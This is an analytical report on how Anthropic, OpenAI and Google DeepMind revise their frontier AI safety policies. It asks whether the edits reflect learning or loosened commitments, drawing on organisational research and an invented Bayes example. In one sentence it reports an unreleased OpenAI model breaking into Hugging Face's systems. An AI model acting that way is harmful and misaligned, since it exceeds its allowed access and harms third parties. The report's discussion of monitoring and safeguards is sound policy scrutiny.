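# Rewriting frontier AI safety policies: how to tell learning from loosened commitments

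## What the policies promise and how often they have been rewritten

Developers of the most capable AI models publish documents that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and what that protection would be. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. This report calls them all scaling policies, because they deal with abilities that may appear as developers scale up their models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published its first version that September.

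The policies began as voluntary promises. Each company writes its own rules, runs the tests, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and amends the text. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued a total of fifteen versions of three documents.

### From a test result to a safeguard

A scaling policy consists of if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". X is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A developer can make such a promise years before any model comes near the threshold, and the promise requires little of the developer until one does. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same approach as "responsible capability scaling", in which companies set thresholds in advance, commit to specific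 protections at each one, and are prepared to pause if the protections are missing.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 is an unusually complete example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the two thresholds that apply in each area. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

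A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the test material may have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser, where it chained flaws together until it could run commands on the underlying machine. They also tested it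 on a hardened operating system, where it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra in August where that work fell short of stricter security controls. That month it also isolated the environments where it tested the model and monitored the model's written reasoning and actions. This fits OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it.

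Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests, limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and added monitors that can stop the model mid-task. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level.

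The if-then rule does not account for every delay that summer. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The rule also leaves the decision to OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company said it would bring in government agencies and outside organisations, but only to test Astra.

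Keeping the promise took money and time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and wrote of "great cost and delays" from the new security standards. A developer facing these costs has a reason to want a looser rule, but it has also just learned in detail which parts of the rule work.

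An edit can change any part of this chain: the wording of the threshold, the evidence that counts towards it, the safeguard, when the safeguard falls due, or who signs off. Even a one-word edit can matter. If OpenAI's Critical threshold had required exploits in "most" hardened systems instead of "many", the same test results might not have been enough to reach it.

### Three vocabularies for one idea

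Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3, that become stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI refers to High and Critical capability. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody took protective measures.

Anthropic has changed what it means by "ASL", which can confuse readers who compare versions of its policy. At first the term could describe a model as well as its safeguards. In October 2024 the company narrowed it to the safeguards. Since February 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic has used the term only for protections it already maintains, because it came to think that listing exact controls for future models was "overly rigid".

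The policies also define the same danger differently. In the definitions METR collected in December 2025, Anthropic's threshold for weapons assistance was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High threshold covered meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looked at whether a model would raise the expected harm from people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds but not another, even if all three companies applied their definitions correctly.

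### How the idea spread

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and METR reports that four more joined later. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies, but the agreement created an expectation that other developers would publish them too. Governments returned to the agreement at later meetings. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented its Preparedness Framework as part of its progress on the promises made at Seoul and at the earlier summit at Bletchley in England.

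By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had signed, so at least eight signatories had no published policy that METR counted.

The twelve documents differ in what they promise. All include measures against misuse of a deployed model, and eleven include measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. Only nine contain capability thresholds. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none, so the "if" half of their promise is missing or much vaguer. Nine documents set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. xAI sets them for deployment but not for development, and it says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which is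 weaker than a promise to use them.

All twelve do provide for some kind of oversight, and all twelve provide for updating the policy itself.

### The versions so far

The dates and descriptions for Anthropic below come from the changelog in its July 2026 policy and the version list on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The date for the first version of OpenAI's framework comes from OpenAI (2023). Google DeepMind lists the dates of its four versions but does not summarise what changed in each.

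| Developer | Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, built on AI Safety Levels |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from required safeguards; adds a threshold for AI research; makes testing methods less prescriptive |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
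| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Changes which insiders ASL-3 security must guard against |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; introduces published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports (periodic public assessments of catastrophic risk) |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic may pause even where no rule requires it |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
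| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated research threshold again; changes the scope and circulation of Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Settles on two levels, High and Critical; moves persuasion risks to other policies |
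| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Second version |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Third version; has Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Update to the third version |

Counting versions is a poor way of measuring change. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a single footnote, while 3.0 replaced the whole document, and four more versions followed it in under five months. OpenAI looks like the steadiest of the three with one revision in almost three years, but another was on its way: Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had begun to rewrite the framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. When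 it released Astra two weeks later, it was still applying the existing levels. (OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sits beside the Preparedness Framework and does not replace it.)

The revisions are unsurprising in themselves. OpenAI called its framework "a living document" in the first version and again in 2025. Anthropic uses the same phrase and says it always intended its policy to be one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives that claim some support by listing regular updating among the commitments in the original 2023 policy. Google DeepMind avoids the phrase but says it will keep developing its framework as it identifies new risks. These companies were writing rules for models that did not exist yet, based on tests that barely existed, so a policy that never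 changed would also have been a bad sign.

### One edit, two readings

So knowing that a policy was revised is of little use without knowing what kind of revision it was. Anthropic's first policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months' worth of accumulated improvements to a model following its main training run. Version 2.0 extended this to six months' worth. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

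On the learning reading, the company found that assessing every three months hurt the quality of the work, and it corrected the rule. On the goalposts reading, the company relaxed the rule because keeping it had become burdensome, and found a respectable reason afterwards. The published text fits both readings, because longer gaps between assessments lighten the company's burden whether or not the assessments improve, and a company that wanted slack could publish the same explanation as one that had learned something.

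An edit matters more when it changes a policy's central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures keep the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to keep that commitment regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic (2026) said the new version reflected more than two years of learning about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings".

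*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted on an internet forum after the April 2025 revision, credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with giving proper attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it also complains that the sections on safeguards mostly omit how much assurance OpenAI must have that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company can show a better understanding of a danger and promise less about it in the same revision, which is a good reason to judge the edits one at a time.

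## Two explanations of why an organisation rewrites its own rules

Social scientists have spent decades studying how organisations such as ministries, hospitals and space agencies write and change their own rules. Some study how an organisation can find and fix faults in its rules, and the learning reading is based on their work. Others study how rules loosen while the people responsible for them still believe, or at least say publicly, that standards are holding. Their work provides the best support for the goalposts reading. Most of this research was not about AI scaling policies, so it suggests mechanisms to look for but doesn't establish which reading fits any AI company.

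### Learning from a rule's side effects

The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in the 1980s and 1990s that modern societies spend a growing share of their effort on problems that modernisation created, such as pollution and industrial accidents. He called this reflexive modernisation. He used "reflexive" in a sense closer to reflex than to reflection, because the side effects of industry affect the society that produced them whether or not anyone thinks about them.

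Voß, Kemp and Bauknecht (2006), in *Reflexive governance*, applied the idea to governing. They observed that much of governments' work is repairing the unintended consequences of earlier attempts to govern. They call simply running into those consequences "first-order reflexivity". "Second-order reflexivity" can follow when people recognise the pattern and change how they handle problems, allowing for uncertainty and the limits of their control. Reflexive governance in this fuller sense means that those who govern examine and change their own assumptions, goals and procedures in light of their effects.

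The trouble Anthropic reported with its three-month testing rule is an example of first-order reflexivity, and it would have happened even if nobody at the company had noticed. The move to six months would count as second-order reflexivity if Anthropic had also asked why it expected frequent tests to be good tests, and set up a way to find out whether six months is wrong too.

The success of this kind of governing is hard to judge because the goals may change along the way. Every change of goal looks like a failure by the standard of the original goals, but hardly anything does by the standard of the new ones. Voß and colleagues therefore recommend judging the process, above all whether people with different views can take part on an equal footing. They warn that people can misuse reflexive arrangements, and that real cases involve plenty of opportunism, rhetoric and power struggles. They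 remain fairly hopeful, because even people who argue only to win must answer the objections they cannot safely ignore, and a plan that survives those objections tends to be stronger. A company that writes and amends its own policy may never face an objection it has to answer.

In *Sustainability and reflexive governance*, the introduction to the same book, Voß and Kemp (2006) proposed five strategies: combining different kinds of knowledge, experimenting and adapting, anticipating long-term effects, setting goals with others, and carrying out plans with others. An AI developer could attempt the second and third alone, but the other three require other people.

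Later in the book, the editors add a complication they call the efficacy paradox. Decision-makers have to open a question to more facts and objections to get a robust answer, but they have to close it again to act. A developer that reopens its scaling policy every few weeks gives nobody a rule to rely on, while one that never reopens it will end up applying old rules to models its staff had not imagined. The editors suggest alternating between a phase of wide discussion and a phase in which the decision stands and people find out how it works in practice. It therefore helps to know whether each version of a scaling policy stood long enough for anyone to test it.

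Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, say that responsible research needs anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. An institution is reflexive in their sense if its members examine their own commitments and assumptions and remember that others may see the issue differently. It is responsive if it can change direction as knowledge, circumstances and public values change. An organisation can have either quality without the other. For example, a company might publish candid criticism of its own policy without changing it, or rewrite the policy every year without asking what its clauses are for.

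### The thermostat and who sets it

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied learning in organisations, drew a distinction that closely fits scaling policies. In a 1978 passage quoted in the profile *Chris Argyris*, they compare single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heat on or off to keep a room at a set temperature. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error so that it can carry on with its present policies or reach its present objectives. In double-loop learning, the correction changes the organisation's "underlying norms, policies and objectives", as when someone asks whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature.

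The move from three months to six is single-loop learning, if it is learning at all, because Anthropic still wanted to notice a dangerous ability in time and changed how often it checked for one. Version 3.0 of the same policy may be double-loop learning, because Anthropic stopped promising to keep its central commitment whatever its rivals did, which changed what the policy was meant to achieve. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 is a smaller case, since it changed which dangers the framework covers.

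Double-loop learning is the more impressive kind, but it is harder to verify because it changes the standard for judging the organisation. If a room is too cold and someone lowers the thermostat setting, the thermostat will show no fault afterwards, whether they lowered it because the old setting wasted fuel or because nobody wanted to pay the heating bill. The deeper the lesson a company claims to have learned, the less an outsider can check it against the old goal, because the company has changed its mind about that goal.

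Argyris doubted that organisations often manage double-loop learning. People who fear losing or looking incompetent tend to keep control of the task, protect themselves and avoid any public test of their reasoning. According to a later summary of this research in *Chris Argyris*, these habits make double-loop learning "all but impossible" when much is at stake, which is when organisations need it most. Argyris and close associates did most of the research, so this is better treated as an informed suspicion than as a law. Still, it is a reason to be a little sceptical when a company in a commercial race reports a fundamental rethink, and to check whether the company states its reasons in a way that would let others show if they were wrong.

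Argyris and Schön also distinguished the theory people profess from the one they act on, and found that people often cannot see the gap between their own two. A scaling policy is a professed theory. Even if the people who wrote it believe every word, the company's conduct under pressure will be a better guide to the rules it follows.

### How rules lose their grip

John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation's practice can differ from its professed rules. Organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and having them brings legitimacy. But following the structures to the letter might get in the way of the work, so organisations let their practice diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a firm might have a safety committee that meets and takes minutes while the engineers release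 products on the same schedule they would have kept without it.

The Seoul agreement of 2024 created this kind of outside expectation for AI developers. If decoupling explains the revisions, we should expect them to add things that are easy to display, such as committees, reports and statements of principle, and to loosen the clauses that could delay a model.

Pure decoupling, though, gives a company little reason to rewrite anything, because it could leave the impressive promise on paper and ignore it. A company that loosens a clause before acting against it is treating the text as a constraint, or at least as something that others might use against it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts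 as a violation remains unclear. Such a law makes an empty promise riskier, which gives a company more reason to amend it. Some weakened clauses may therefore be a sign that the policies have started to constrain the companies that wrote them.

Nils Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) describes organisations that face demands they cannot all meet. They may satisfy one audience with talk, another with decisions and a third with action, and talking one way can make it easier to keep acting another way. AI developers have investors and customers who want new models soon, and governments and some employees who want caution. On Brunsson's account, a developer revising its safety policy would keep the broad principles, perhaps in stronger language, but soften the clauses that would delay a release, and its announcement would focus on the principles.

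Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how standards can slip without hypocrisy. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in shuttle booster rockets. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and what they accepted on one flight became the baseline for the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers were largely following procedure, and they thought they were learning from the flights.

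This complicates the learning explanation. An organisation can have data, analysis and honest staff at every step and still end up accepting something it would never have agreed to all at once. In a scaling policy, the same process would produce a series of small changes, mostly in one direction, each of which looks reasonable compared with the previous version. To see the drift, a reader has to compare the newest version with the first. Vaughan's history also weakens one common kind of evidence, that a company relaxed a rule and nothing terrible followed, because the shuttle's first 24 flights also passed without disaster.

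Vaughan's second idea was structural secrecy. In a large organisation, specialists see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how all the small departures add up. The people who announce a new policy may therefore not know everything that changed in it.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how much AI companies disclose when they revise their policies, explains that structural secrecy and decoupling lead to different expectations about the revision account. Under structural secrecy, the people writing the account describe the changes they meant to make and miss others, but they have no reason to miss more loosened clauses than tightened ones. Under decoupling, loosened clauses should go missing more often, because the account is part of what the company displays to outsiders. Even that pattern would not prove an intention to hide anything, since, as Zhu points out, the people who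 write changelogs may be fond of the new procedures they helped to design. A company that loosened a rule after learning it was faulty, however, has good reason to announce the change, because the fault justifies it.

### Learning about safety and learning about politics

Even when a company has plainly learned something, it matters what it learned. In *Policy Learning and Failure*, May (1992) distinguished policy learning from political learning. Policy learning is about whether a policy's tools work, or whether it addresses the right problem and pursues the right goals. Political learning is about how to win support for a policy or defend it from attack. A developer that wrote vaguer thresholds because critics kept quoting its precise ones back at it would have learned something true and useful to itself, but nothing about safety.

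May argued that a changed policy is only a first hint of learning, and that each kind of learning needs its own further evidence. Evidence of a lesson about tools would be a better understanding of how the tool performs, drawn from experience or a formal evaluation. For a lesson about goals, it would be a change in people's beliefs about what causes the problem, and for political learning, a better grasp of which strategies will gain support. So to treat Anthropic's six-month interval as a lesson about tools, one would need records of what the hurried tests missed. Treating the change to its central commitment as a lesson about goals would require an argument for why a promise that ignores rivals fails to reduce the danger, and some sign that the people who made the promise used to think otherwise.

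Organisations also draw lessons that the evidence does not support. Birkland gives an example from the United States in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. Yet emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well, given the scale of the attacks. The failures that let the attacks happen were in intelligence, defence planning and immigration controls. The attacks therefore gave little reason for the reform, and Birkland argues that the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to deal with natural disasters. Similarly, a company's experience supports a change to its scaling policy only if that experience bears on the clause that changed.

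Documents that announce lessons need to be read with the same care. The Scholars Strategy Network's research profile *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his argument that officials often write post-disaster "lessons learned" reports in great haste and with little information. Birkland calls these reports "fantasy documents" because the officials are responding to political goals, not administrative ones. Such a report may accurately record what went wrong without showing that anyone learned from it.

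A deeper problem is that an organisation reviewing itself chooses the questions. Leong and Howlett complain that studies of policy learning often take for granted how people recognise success or failure. Brian Wynne's work on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, shows what can go wrong. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills there, and government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks. They had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the hills are peaty, and the restrictions went on for years. The scientists corrected their estimate but were slow to question their assumption that farmers had little to teach them about the land. Wynne concluded that scientific institutions tend to examine their results, and the public's understanding of them, more readily than their own framing of the problem.

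An AI developer could make the same mistake in good faith. It could carefully study whether to test every three months or every six, and never ask whether the company that sells the model should decide when the tests are good enough. Andrew Stirling, whose version of reflexivity Voß and colleagues discuss, adds that how people appraise something depends partly on the commitments they have already made to it. Staff who have spent two years building a model are therefore not neutral judges of a rule that might stop it.

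### When both readings are true

The learning and goalposts readings can both be right about the same edit, because a company can learn that a promise is expensive to keep. In 2026, OpenAI learned from experience about the cost of its new monitoring. If it loosened the monitoring requirement next year, it could truthfully cite that experience, even if critics were also right that it had loosened the rule to save money.

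A company can reasonably consider what a rule costs. An expensive rule that prevents very little harm is a bad rule, and the money might buy more safety elsewhere. But a promise in a scaling policy is meant to hold when keeping it is costly, so cost alone is not a good reason to drop it. The company should also have found that the rule does less good than it once thought, or say openly that it is now accepting more risk.

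Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frontier AI safety policies against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 34%. They suggested that the policies may be more useful for helping companies improve their own methods than for helping outsiders hold those companies to account. Vague wording and frequent revision are much more of a problem in a promise than in a working document.

Both readings can be partly true, so it helps to compare them by asking a question with only one answer. Would the company have made this change if keeping the old rule had been no burden? If so, the learning reading is the better explanation, even if the company also welcomed the relief. If not, the goalposts reading is better, even if the company also learned a good deal. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but some facts are more likely under one answer than the other.

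A weakened clause is, on its own, poor evidence of why a company rewrote its policy. Careful people who write rules for models that do not exist yet often make some of them too strict. A company could later loosen those rules because it has learned more or because it is under commercial pressure. A tightened clause is equally poor evidence, because a company under pressure can still tighten rules in ways that do not restrict its plans.

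### A calculation with invented numbers

Evidence counts only to the extent that it is likelier under one reading than under the other. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Start with the odds that the learning reading is right, and for each new fact multiply them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if the learning reading is right ÷ chance of the fact if the goalposts reading is right)

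The numbers below are invented and don't describe any real company. In this example, an observer starts with no opinion either way and learns four facts about a revision, one at a time.

| Fact | Chance if learning | Chance if goalposts | Odds of learning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| The company describes the change as a lesson from experience | 95% | 95% | 1 to 1 (50%) |
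| The new clause is weaker | 60% | 90% | 2 to 3 (40%) |
| Test records from before the revision show the old rule failing | 50% | 10% | 10 to 3 (77%) |
| The change came weeks before the old rule would have applied | 10% | 40% | 5 to 6 (45%) |

The company's explanation doesn't change the odds, because almost any company would give the same one. The weaker clause changes them slightly. The old test records shift them a lot towards learning, since a company that only wanted an easier rule would seldom have such records on file. The timing then cancels most of that shift, so the observer's final odds are close to the starting odds.

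Multiplying like this assumes that the facts are independent once we know which reading is right, and they often are not. A company nearing a threshold gains a motive to relax its rules, but it also runs more tests and so finds more faults in them. Given the test records, a late change might therefore be less suspicious than the table implies. If the chance of a late change under the learning reading were 20% instead of 10%, the final odds would be 5 to 3 in favour of learning, or about 63%, so this one debatable judgement is enough to change the answer.

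The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially gave learning a 20% chance would, using the numbers in the table, end at about 17%. Two reasonable people could therefore agree on every fact in a revision and still disagree about why the company made it, unless some of those facts are much more likely under one explanation than the other.

### Seven tests for a revision

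Researchers have turned this kind of theory into checklists before. *A balancing act*, a study of how cities manage the shift to sustainability, turned the strategies proposed by Voß and Kemp into questions for case studies, such as who helps define the problem and what mechanisms exist for changing course. The seven tests below do something similar for scaling policies. They are this report's own arrangement, not an established scale, and no one has worked out how much weight each deserves.

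Some of the tests follow directly from the research. The test of evidence comes from May's demand for more than a changed text, and Birkland's example shows why the evidence must fit the clause. Argyris's concern with public testing is relevant to checkability, and conduct afterwards needs checking because practice can differ from professed rules. The test of disclosure uses the different expectations that follow from decoupling and structural secrecy. The last test draws on the argument by Voß and colleagues that people learn from objections they cannot safely ignore.

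Independence from rivals needs more careful judgement than the rest. A company might learn that halting alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead, which would be a lesson about safety as well as competition. Because that lesson would also be very convenient for the company, an outsider should ask what evidence it has that rivals would behave as it fears, and whether it tried to get them to stop too.

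Some tests are also easier than others for a company to pass without having learned anything. A full list of changes takes a few days to write. It is much harder to stick to a new rule when it delays a valuable model, or to give outsiders the power to hold up an amendment. A company that only wanted looser rules would rarely do either, so passing these harder tests should be stronger evidence that it has learned something.

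| Test | Question to ask | What the learning reading predicts | What the goalposts reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Did the company know of a specific fault in the old rule before changing it? | Dated findings that bear on the clause that changed | General appeals to experience, or findings about something else |
| Checkability | Can an outsider still tell whether the company has kept the rule? | Wording as easy to check as before, or proof that the old measure misled | Numbers, dates and named tests give way to the company's judgement |
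| Timing | How close was the old rule to applying? | Changes follow findings, whether or not a model is near a threshold | Changes cluster just before the old rule would cause delay or expense |
| Independence from rivals | Would the reason for the change hold if the company had no rivals? | Usually yes; if not, the company shows evidence of how rivals would act | The main reason is that others promise less or move faster |
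| Conduct afterwards | Does the company keep the new rule when that is costly? | It keeps the rule, and checks whether the change fixed the fault | It loosens the rule again, or ignores it, as costs rise |
| Disclosure | Does the revision account identify loosened clauses as clearly as tightened ones? | Yes, with the fault in each old clause as the reason for loosening it | It features additions and leaves out or blurs what the company loosened |
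| Outsiders' power to object | Could anyone outside the company delay the change or force an answer first? | The company invites objections early and accepts some outside check | Outsiders hear of the change once it is in force, and the company judges its own reasons |

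## Revisions that cite experience or evidence

A company passes the test of evidence if it can name something the old rule handled badly and the new rule addresses only that problem. Finding a problem is fairly easy, since anyone who works under a new policy for a year will find real faults in it. Limiting the revision to that problem is harder, because a company can use a fault in one clause as an excuse to loosen several others.

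Anthropic's revision of October 2024 is a good case to start with, because the company published a list of its own failures alongside it.

### Four shortfalls at Anthropic

Before replacing the first version of its policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed that version. It reported four shortfalls and judged that each had posed minimal risk. Anthropic concluded from this that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

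In one shortfall, Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that staff used the extra days to improve the tests. Version 2.0 clarified how to count the interval and doubled it to six months. On its own, a three-day delay supports a much smaller change, such as a week's grace period. A commenter under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical forum post from the same month, suggested a likely cause. The old rule implied that staff had to finish each round within three months of finishing the previous one, although they couldn't know how long a round would take. A deadline for starting the tests would have solved this.

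Anthropic's complaint about hurried tests is therefore the only justification left for the longer interval. But the company gave no figures for how long a round of testing took and no examples of what the hurried tests missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the right interval was six months, four months, or three months with more staff.

The change was also narrower than it sounds. Anthropic kept a separate rule requiring full tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The six-month interval applies to improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting. The forum post's author thought six months was fine for now but worried about models closer to being dangerous. Anthropic had written in 2023 that higher levels of risk might call for more frequent tests, for example at every doubling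 of effective compute. Its models had not reached those levels by October 2024, so the longer interval didn't break a promise, but it was a move away from more frequent testing.

The next shortfall concerned tests of whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its policy with others it considered better, without amending the policy, which on one reading it should have done. Anthropic blamed an ambiguity in the text. A careful critic's misreading gives this explanation some outside support, and is better evidence than the company's word. The critic, who wrote the forum post, first accused Anthropic of misdescribing a clear rule, but backed down after another commenter worked through the wording.

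Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by no longer naming tests in advance and instead requiring a written argument that a model is far enough below each threshold. It could have let staff substitute any test at least as demanding as the old one, provided they recorded the change. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, a reason that at least fits the shortfall.

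Another change in version 2.0 doesn't. The old policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The new one made this ability a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3. It cited no finding that had changed its mind. In the discussion under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commenter asked why a company with a year's more information needed more flexibility, when it might have been expected to need less. (The same commenter withdrew a claim that the old policy had fixed all its tests in advance.)

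Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, which are ways of getting a model to show its full ability. One was chain-of-thought prompting, where the tester asks the model to reason step by step. The other was best-of-N, where the tester collects several answers and keeps the best. Without these methods, a model can look less capable than it is.

This shortfall arose because staff hadn't fully followed version 1.0, which already called for methods close to the company's best. Anthropic's remedy of tracking such gaps systematically is sensible. But version 2.0 also replaced the old policy's figure for elicitation effort, 1% of compute, with a general requirement to match what realistic attackers could do. It does set a minimum of basic fine-tuning (extra training) for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. That minimum includes neither of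 the methods Anthropic had left out, though adding them would have taken one line.

The omission probably did no harm at the time. The forum post quotes an earlier Anthropic test report in which staff expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's abilities, and contrasts this with the company's later view that the risk was low. An Anthropic employee replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push it past them. The post's author agreed with that conclusion.

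The last shortfall involved a safety margin. Version 1.0 called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5). If the true margin were only three, the same model could end up a third past the dangerous level before anyone tested it again.

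Anthropic reported that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. This is the best evidence on the list, because a rule that relies on a measurement that can't be made gives false assurance. Version 2.0 replaced the margin with informal forecasts of how a model would perform by the next round of tests.

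But not knowing the margin is a reason to test more often. If Anthropic had tested at every doubling, a true margin of just over two would have been enough. The company argued that the risk was minimal for now because abilities were improving smoothly with scale, and accepted that numerical predictions might become necessary later. It could have suspended the sixfold margin and stated the conditions for restoring it, but it set none.

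Anthropic does fairly well on the first part of the test of evidence, because it named specific problems and at least three of them came from the wording or design of the old rules. It does less well on the second part, because several changes went further than the problems required. Not all the changes eased the demands on the company, though. In response to the lesson about compliance, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures.

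### Opposite decisions about persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its policy. Both companies faced much the same danger, so comparing their decisions shows how much each relied on evidence.

OpenAI's original framework set a very high bar for Critical persuasion. The definition, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it introduced five criteria for the risks it would track, which had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. According to the revised framework, persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and many of the problems needed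 solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would continue to restrict political uses of its products, study how persuasive its models were, and investigate misuse.

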